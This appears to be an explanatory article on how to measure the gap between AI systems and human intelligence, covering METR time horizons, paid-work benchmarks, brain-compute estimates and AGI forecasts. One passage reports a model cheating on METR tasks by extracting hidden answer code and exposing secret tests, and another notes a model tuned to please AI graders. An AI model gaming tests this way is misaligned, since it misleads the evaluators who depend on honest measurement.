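Predicting a whole sample's results from part of it is also much easier than predicting the world's results from a sample. When the models estimated how the world's population would do on the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the test-takers' actual results by an average of 17 points, and Grok 3's by 34. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the test-takers were mainly young students and the world's population would probably do worse. But the two models can't both be right, and nobody has the data to tell which is closer.

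Using the whole world's population as the reference also makes the average easier for a machine to reach than if the comparison were with healthy adults, because the population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the population only fixes the scale, like the choice of the metre, and that testers can then place any group of people on it.

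Romero and colleagues call the result a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and level 4 is twice level 2 in any base. In base 10, level 2 means that 1 person in 100 succeeds, and level 4 means that 1 in 10,000 does. But the levels measure how rare success is, so a system at level 4 needn't be twice as able as one at level 2. If schools everywhere got better, more people could answer the questions, and both the questions and the machine would drop to lower levels even though the machine hadn't changed. The scale also has an upper limit, as percentiles do. With about 8 billion people alive, a question that only one of them can answer is at level 9.9 in base 10, and a problem that nobody can solve has no finite level.

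### The objection that minds have no single order

Some critics think better data wouldn't help, because there is no single order of intelligence to discover. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks readers to rank animals including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and says science has found no such ranking. By his account, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

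In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any way of choosing, weighting and combining tasks into a single score has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. In their view, one absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. For the same reason, they don't take a high score on an IQ test as proof of broad ability.

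Two sets of weights can rank the same models differently without either set being wrong. Epoch also calculates separate mathematics and software engineering scores for models on its index. In Lee's figures, Astra has a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 has 167 in software engineering. Suppose Fable had 165 in mathematics. If the two subjects count equally, Astra leads by 167 to 166. If mathematics counts for a quarter and software engineering for three-quarters, Fable leads by 166.5 to 165.5.

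Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch scales its separate scores for mathematics and programming to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If Astra scores higher in mathematics, that means only that it compares better with other models in mathematics than in programming, not that it is better at mathematics in any absolute sense.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single number loses less information when abilities are closely correlated. Language models' scores on different written tests are closely correlated, which is why Epoch's index predicts them fairly well. The objection is stronger when comparing a machine with a person, because their strengths differ much more than Astra's and Fable's do. A modest change in the weight given to memory or manual skill could reverse which one scores higher.

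Kelly's conclusion still goes too far. If one system is better than another at every ability on the list, it scores higher under any weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. An adult who is better than a toddler at everything we test is more intelligent on any such weighting. So minds have a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. Kelly expects that no machine will ever do everything better than people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think machines will probably keep some weaknesses, but these are forecasts and could be wrong.

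Weights are also less arbitrary when the score has a specific purpose. A hospital choosing a system to check prescriptions can reasonably give pharmacology a lot of weight and chess none. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about a score for intelligence in general, which has no such purpose to determine the weights.

The best reply to the objection is to replace the single score with a profile, as Burnell and colleagues do. A profile across ADeLe's 18 demands might show that a system performs at a level only 1 person in 10,000 reaches in knowledge of natural science, but at a level half of all people reach in understanding other minds. Nobody has to decide how to weigh these abilities against each other. Someone who thinks a demand is missing can add it without changing the other results, whereas adding a benchmark to an average changes the overall score.

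The objection still partly applies to a profile, because each of its scales is a small composite too. "Natural science" covers physics and biology, and a system may be much better at one of them. If a machine's strengths are unusual even within a single field, it could answer some questions at level 4 and fail others at level 1. Testers can check for this by plotting the system's success rate at each level. If success falls steadily as the level rises, one number summarises the ability reasonably well. If it rises and falls irregularly, the scale isn't measuring a single ability in that system, and the tester has to split the scale or stop using it to compare the system with people.

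## The gap measured in human working time and paid work

An employer deciding whether to use a machine wants to know which jobs it can finish, and a profile of its abilities shows this only indirectly. Some definitions of AGI are therefore based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Like Gubrud's definition, this one doesn't require a system to learn, so a machine that did most jobs from stored knowledge would qualify. Physical skill counts, because people pay for nursing and roofing as well as programming. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, doesn't count, however much intelligence it takes.

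The word "most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. If office work made up 40 per cent of jobs but 60 per cent of wages, a machine that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would be an AGI by wages but not by jobs. The standard could also get harder to meet as machines improve, because prices change once machines can do the work. If a machine translates contracts for almost nothing, translation may become a smaller share of the economy, and work that machines still do badly would then make up a larger share.

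Researchers have measured how long the tasks a machine can finish would take a person. They have also measured how often a machine's work is as good as a paid professional's, but nobody has tested a machine across the whole economy.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation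 takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times in a harness, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
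3. The researchers fit a curve that predicts a model's success from the logarithm of task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and do the same for 80 per cent.

The curve uses the formula from item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

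*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also treats the method as an application of item response theory. Unlike Epoch, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to do it, so the difficulty doesn't change when new models come out. The results are in hours, which are easy to understand.

A five-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which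 tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them.

### What happens at higher success rates

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite and found a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to calculate the slope of the curve.

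A success rate of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. The 50 per cent horizon, 289 minutes, is 10.7 times the 80 per cent horizon, or about 3.4 doublings. The odds of success therefore fall by a factor of four over 3.4 doublings, or by about a third each time the task gets twice as long. This gradual decline implies that Opus 4.5 would still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, but also that its horizon shrinks very quickly as the required success rate rises.

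The second column below continues the same curve to higher success rates. The third uses a different curve, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), based on the assumption that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Both columns start from the same 50 per cent horizon. All values in the last three rows are extrapolated.

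| Success rate | METR's curve | Half-life curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

The half-life curve assumes a constant chance of failure, which makes the 80 per cent horizon about a third of the 50 per cent one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was usually between a quarter and a sixth, and for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, so the assumption seems too simple. But METR's curve may also be wrong for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks that take less than a minute and longer ones, and a smooth curve can't reproduce that jump.

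METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2 per cent of the tasks, even a perfect system could not reach 99 per cent. An employer who needs that much reliability can conclude that Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon is far below five hours, but can't tell whether it is seconds or minutes.

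### The trend and the limits of the test

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first three rows below come from that recalculation. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
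| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 h | Unreliable above 16 h |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. Part of the difference comes from the change in tasks, since the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days with the old suite. When METR changed the suite and the software that runs the tests, the horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes.

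The long horizons are uncertain because METR has few long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes the excitement over Mythos Preview's result, but the result shows only that the model had reached the upper edge of the test.

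Cheating makes the measurement harder. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests. METR could not give a single dependable time horizon for Sol, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

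The way a tester counts cheating can have a large effect on the measured horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and, with Opus 4.5's slope, its horizon would be 5 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figures are 60 per cent and 20 hours. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, they are 50 per cent and 10 hours.

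METR has begun to rely on other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

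### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus argues that the whole method rests on a false premise, that the time people need for a task measures its difficulty. Machines fail at some tasks that people do in a second and easily do others that take people days. Marcus does praise the care that went into the tasks. One of them, writing a program to match payments across time zones and currencies, took people almost 24 hours.

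Within METR's suite, human time is a fairly good guide to how hard a task is for AI. Its logarithm accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' average success from task to task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also finds that human time tracks difficulty well overall, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Marcus's objection matters much more outside the suite. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system might manage day-long programming tasks and fail at a job that takes a receptionist two minutes.

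METR's task times also depend on who does the tasks. Its professionals had the same instructions as the models and usually knew nothing about the project beforehand, like freelancers on their first day. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A task rated at five hours in METR's suite might therefore take an experienced employee between 17 minutes and an hour.

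This helps to explain why models look less capable inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these figures with the horizons that forecasters predicted from Epoch's index, which were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

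If context accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, as it did in METR's small experiment, a factor of about 2 to 7 remains unexplained in OpenAI's case. Some of that may be error in the predicted horizons, which nobody measured directly. The rest is probably due to the messiness of real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. Later METR work found that success also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

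In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and says that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI could soon replace large numbers of office workers. He points out that METR's tasks involve no other people, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes, and that its human sample is small and biased. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. They matter less for comparisons between models, which all face the same tasks.

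Even those comparisons depend on the human times. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on their own suite. The SWE-bench times are estimates for engineers who already know the code, and they seem too short for the easiest problems. Underestimating those times lowers the horizons of weaker models, which makes progress look faster.

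### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a test that covers far more occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, spread over the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks include writing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the machine's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

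The usual score is the share of comparisons that the machine wins or ties. Counting ties this way raises both sides' scores. If the machine wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, both it and the expert would score 60 per cent. A score a little above 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that the machine is better.

In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score on GDPval, a little under 50 per cent, and GPT-5 scored about 40. OpenAI later reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI still uses the test, or something close to it. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 included a "DGPval v2 (internal)", presumably a second version of GDPval. Outsiders can't easily check an internal test. Zvi also complains that the new model is very good at producing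 what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. That would be a problem for GDPval's automated public grading service, but less of one when professionals do the grading.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published in October 2025, instead uses 240 complete freelance projects that people had already done for pay, in fields such as video, architecture, game development and product design. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, but half took less than 12. A system gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded in six projects, or 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 managed 1.7 per cent.

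The same model was as good as a professional about 40 per cent of the time on one test of paid work and less than 2 per cent of the time on the other. Both figures can be right because the tests use different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks are shorter, about seven hours of work on average, and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model. Many of the freelance projects require drawings, animation or sound, and a system that can't open its own video to check it may deliver a broken file.

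Whole projects also give a system more chances to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and a system does each acceptably 70 per cent of the time. It would score 70 per cent on a test of single parts. If the failures are independent, it would score only 2.8 per cent on a test of whole projects, because all ten parts must be acceptable.

GDPval is more useful to a company that has an employee to divide up a project and check the parts, while the Remote Labor Index is more useful to one that wants to hand over the brief and receive the finished product. Neither test comes close to covering the work in OpenAI's definition. Both exclude physical labour, and neither measures how well the machine deals with a client who changes the brief halfway through. The Remote Labor Index's launch scores are also too old to describe the systems of late 2026.

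### What a ratio of hours means

GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes is 61 times as long as GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but this is a ratio of task lengths, not of intelligence. Working out the square root of 2 to a hundred decimal places by hand could take a person most of a day. A computer can do it instantly, but that doesn't show that the computer is close to doing a day's work in an office.

Doublings on METR's chart may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Going from five-minute tasks to ten-minute ones may mostly require fewer mistakes, while going from one-week tasks to two-week ones may require a system to remember what it decided on the first day.

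METR has also tried money as the unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a machine and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The machine is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR measured it using a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Using money makes it possible to compare costs directly, including the cost of computing for experiments, but the result will change whenever wages or computing prices do. The human figure is also very uncertain, because it relies on interviews with two contestants and an AI model's estimates.

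People have no fixed horizon that could define human level. A person may finish a job that takes ten years. The professionals in the original study also failed often. They succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51 per cent), although some of them may have given up. A machine that succeeds half the time on such tasks isn't obviously less reliable than they were.

Anyone who wants to say when the gap has closed must choose a task length as the threshold. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has defined a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues also chose a month, or about 167 working hours, for their forecasts, partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. A firm that hires temporary staff might choose one working day. Claude Mythos Preview meets that standard at a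 success rate of 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent, where Naam puts its horizon at four hours.

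## Direct estimates of the size of the gap

Some researchers have tried to estimate the whole gap between machine and human intelligence without testing machines on tasks, expressing it as a comparison, a percentage or an amount of computing power.

### Winfield's comparison with warp drive

In 2014 Alan Winfield wrote in The Guardian that the gulf between modern computing and human-level AI was as wide as that between current spaceflight and practical faster-than-light travel. He repeated the comparison in the 2018 talk that Robohub published, using Data, the android in Star Trek, as his example of an AGI. He concluded that such a machine would not arrive "any time soon".

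Nobody can turn Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel into a number, because nobody knows whether such travel is possible, and the known laws of physics seem to forbid it. They clearly allow general intelligence, since people have it. The comparison is better read as a claim that engineers were missing some basic idea and could not reach general intelligence by improving what they had. Winfield thought the main thing missing was the ability to apply knowledge from one context in a completely different one. The comparison now holds up poorly, because language models can do some of that, while spacecraft are no closer to the speed of light.

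It also seems inconsistent with the rest of his talk. Winfield rejected a single scale of intelligence and proposed four kinds: morphological (intelligence in the body's design), swarm, individual and social. He said most robots have only two. That would mean four distances to human level, some of which may be much longer than others.

### Hanson's question to researchers

From 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, as a percentage of the distance from its starting point to human level. Hanson explains in *AI Progress Estimate* that he meant each field as people had conceived of it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field by whatever went well.

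Most answers were between 5 and 10 per cent. If a field covers s per cent in 20 years and continues at the same pace, it needs another 20 × (100 − s) ÷ s years to cover the rest. The last column below shows the result for some of the answers.

| Researcher and field | Year | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
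| Claire Cardie, language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. The estimates for language now look too pessimistic. In 2025, nine years after Kautz's answer, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Their test doesn't cover everything Kautz may have had in mind, but it is hard to believe both that 90 per cent of the distance remained in 2016 and that progress continued at the old pace. The low estimates for robotics look more accurate, since robots are still far behind people at housework.

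The survey gives some reason for caution about the steady pace. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a summary from a project that studies AI progress, reports that only one person had noticed acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four, all of whom answered between 2014 and 2016. Kautz and a roboticist had noticed it in the previous five years, and an expert in data analysis had noticed it in the previous two or three.

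The respondents may also have had different ideas of human level. Two said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes) had passed human level 20 years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, which is nearly the same subject, said that her field had come 10 per cent of the way.

Hanson himself distrusts such judgements. In a later piece, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls leaving graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that AI was close. He now thinks that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", and that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. Asking researchers about past progress is safer than asking them for a date, because they know what their field has achieved. But they can't express that progress as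 a percentage without also judging how much remains.

### The computing power of a brain

Hardware seems easier to compare, because engineers can measure a computer's speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

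1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts the estimate for the whole brain at 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. Moravec expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

As a check, he pointed out that Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as Garry Kasparov. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed.

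Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) points out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that imitate the retina's output more closely suggest 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second for the whole brain, though Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures.

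He relies more on counting signals between nerve cells:

1. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells.
2. Each cell fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Imitating the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 arithmetic operations.
4. Multiplying gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers learning, and that the brain's other signalling processes add little. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at any mental task, given the right software. He sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

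By these estimates, the hardware gap had closed by 2020. A $10,000 chip could do up to 10^14 operations per second, so ten of them would nominally match Carlsmith's best guess. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10^17, above his main range. So Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was quite good, but no program in 2020 came close to doing everything a person can do.

Carlsmith had explained why the hardware would not be enough. He compared the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but not how few you could manage with or how to build a bridge. Nobody knew how to write software that would use the computing power as a brain does. Developers can train a network instead of writing the program by hand, but training involves running the network many times, so it takes far more computation than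 using the trained network. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go in training.

### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Lawrence (2017) argues in *Living Together* that the fundamental difference between people and machines is how much of their thinking they can share. He defines an "embodiment factor" as computing power divided by the rate of communication.

| | Computer | Person |
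| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second | 10^10 | 10^18 |
| Bits communicated per second | 10^9 | 10^2 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

A person can speak or read at about 60 bits a second, which Lawrence rounds to 100. He thinks this limit shaped human intelligence, because people can say so little of what they think that they have to model one another's minds. In his example, a man comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and makes her favourite hot drink without either of them speaking. She bursts into tears when she hears the kettle, because she realises he already knows that her mother has died.

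The figures are much less certain than the argument. Lawrence took 10^18 from an estimate for simulating a whole brain, which is 1,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for matching what a brain can do. With Carlsmith's main range, the human factor is between 10^11 and 10^15. The computer in Lawrence's table is an ordinary desktop, and the $10,000 chip from 2020, with the same connection, would have a factor of 10^5. With both changes, the human factor would be between a million and ten billion times the machine's, down from a million billion times in the table.

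That drop doesn't show whether machines have become more like people. Slowing the desktop's connection to 100 bits a second would raise its factor to 100 million from 10 without changing anything inside it. The ratio describes a real difference in kind, but it doesn't measure how far machines are from human intelligence.

### How wide the human range is

Hanson's percentages treat human level as a single point. If people are spread widely along the scale, a machine could take decades to pass them all, but if they are bunched together, it might pass them almost at once.

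Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks levels of human intelligence are bunched together. The essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, says that in everyday life intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own scale puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close to the low end, and continues far beyond Einstein. *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the same case and adds that accidents of biology, such as the size of skull that can pass through the birth canal, limit human intelligence.

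If this is right, there may be little warning. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, and then might pass an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks. The figures for chess come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), those for Go from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and those for the other two tasks from AI Impacts (2020).

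| Task | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Chess programs took about five decades to cross the human range. Their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. It then rose to 3,558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph by Moravec, so the early pace is uncertain, but even with an error of a few hundred points, the crossing would have taken decades rather than days.

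AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability seems large relative to the space below it. The choice of tasks may partly explain this. People invented chess and Go to separate good players from bad ones, so these games are designed to show a wide range of skill. Much of that range also comes from practice, since a beginner has hardly played and a champion has trained for years. For some other tasks, nobody can say when programs crossed the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to date these crossings and found that developers had often tested their programs only against experts.

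Yudkowsky's side argues that human brains are so similar that human ability must fall in a narrow band. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that the brains are very similar but disputes the conclusion. Katja Grace, who wrote the pages on chess and Go, suggests that people carry different numbers of slightly harmful mutations. A small difference between brains could greatly affect ability, just as two cars of the same model can perform very differently if one has a flat tyre and a blocked fuel line.

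*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* suggests several ways to reconcile the two sides. Chess may use so little of what brains are good at that weak players are nearly as bad as possible. Or a machine that seems to spend years at human level may be superhuman at some parts of the task and hopeless at others. A self-driving car, for example, may react faster than any driver but cope badly with ice.

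Even comparing animals doesn't settle how wide the human range is, because the answer depends on the scale. The essay gives the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (5 times against 3), but the step from chimp to person is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Yudkowsky's picture requires a scale for minds on which such distances are meaningful, and nobody has one.

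The time a machine takes to cross the human range can at least be measured, and recent language models have crossed parts of it faster than chess programs did. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, and models were solving research problems about three years later. But the same models still don't retain information between conversations, so a general system may cross the human range at a different time for each ability.

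### From a distance to a date

Dividing the size of the gap by the rate of progress gives an estimate of when machines will close it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which drew on Carlsmith's work. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using the brain and other biological comparisons as guides. She then estimated how fast developers' "effective compute" would grow, counting both the computing power they can afford and improvements in how efficiently they use it. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

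Scott Alexander reviews the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later measurements put the figure at 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of six image-recognition models, and had acknowledged that she had researched this part least.

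The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose developers in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute:

- At 3.6-fold growth, log(10^12) ÷ log(3.6) = 21.6 years, which gives 2041 or 2042.
- At 10.7-fold growth, log(10^12) ÷ log(10.7) = 11.7 years, which gives 2031 or 2032.

A revised model by Tom Davidson, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, showed a similar shift, from 2043 with the old growth rates to 2030 with the new ones.

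Alexander thinks the choice of target mattered much less. If an AGI needs 1,000 times more computation than expected, growth of 10.7-fold a year makes up the difference in about three years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the target was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Both can be right, because how much the target matters depends on how uncertain it is. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, about 10^45 operations, compared with 10^23 for training GPT-3. Even at 10.7-fold a year, an increase of that size would take 21 years.

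No one has tested the corrected date yet, either. Alexander says that 2030 matches the current mood, but this shows only that one estimate agrees with others.

An even simpler forecast extends the AGI score in a straight line. The score rose 30 points, from 27 to 57 per cent, in the 29 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, so a model would score 100 per cent in early 2029. Other straight lines through the same two models give very different dates.

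| What the line follows | Date it reaches 100% |
| --- | --- |
| Total score | Early 2029 |
| Total score, without the pace gained from adding images and sound | Autumn 2030 |
| Fourati's coherence measure (7 to 24) | Mid-2036 |
| Long-term memory storage (0 to 0) | Never |

The second row leaves out 10 of the 30 points because companies can add the ability to process images and sound to a model only once. The last row is the most serious problem for the forecast. A model with no long-term memory storage can't score more than 90, however good it is at everything else. Speed and accurate memory retrieval also did not improve. These three abilities account for 23 of the missing points, so extrapolating each ability separately gives a total that stops at 77.

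That doesn't show that 2029 is too early. The score for vision jumped once models could take in images, and the score for long-term memory might jump too if researchers find a good method. But the date then depends on when they find it, and extrapolating from past scores can't predict that.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about ten months at the pace since 2024 but 22 months at the average pace since 2019. Neither calculation allows for obstacles that appear only in month-long work.

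### What experts' dates refer to

Adam Khoja gives an even chance that a model will have an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028. This is close to the straight-line projection, which passes 95 around September of that year. His target includes lasting memory but not physical skill. Alexander says that most current estimates for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

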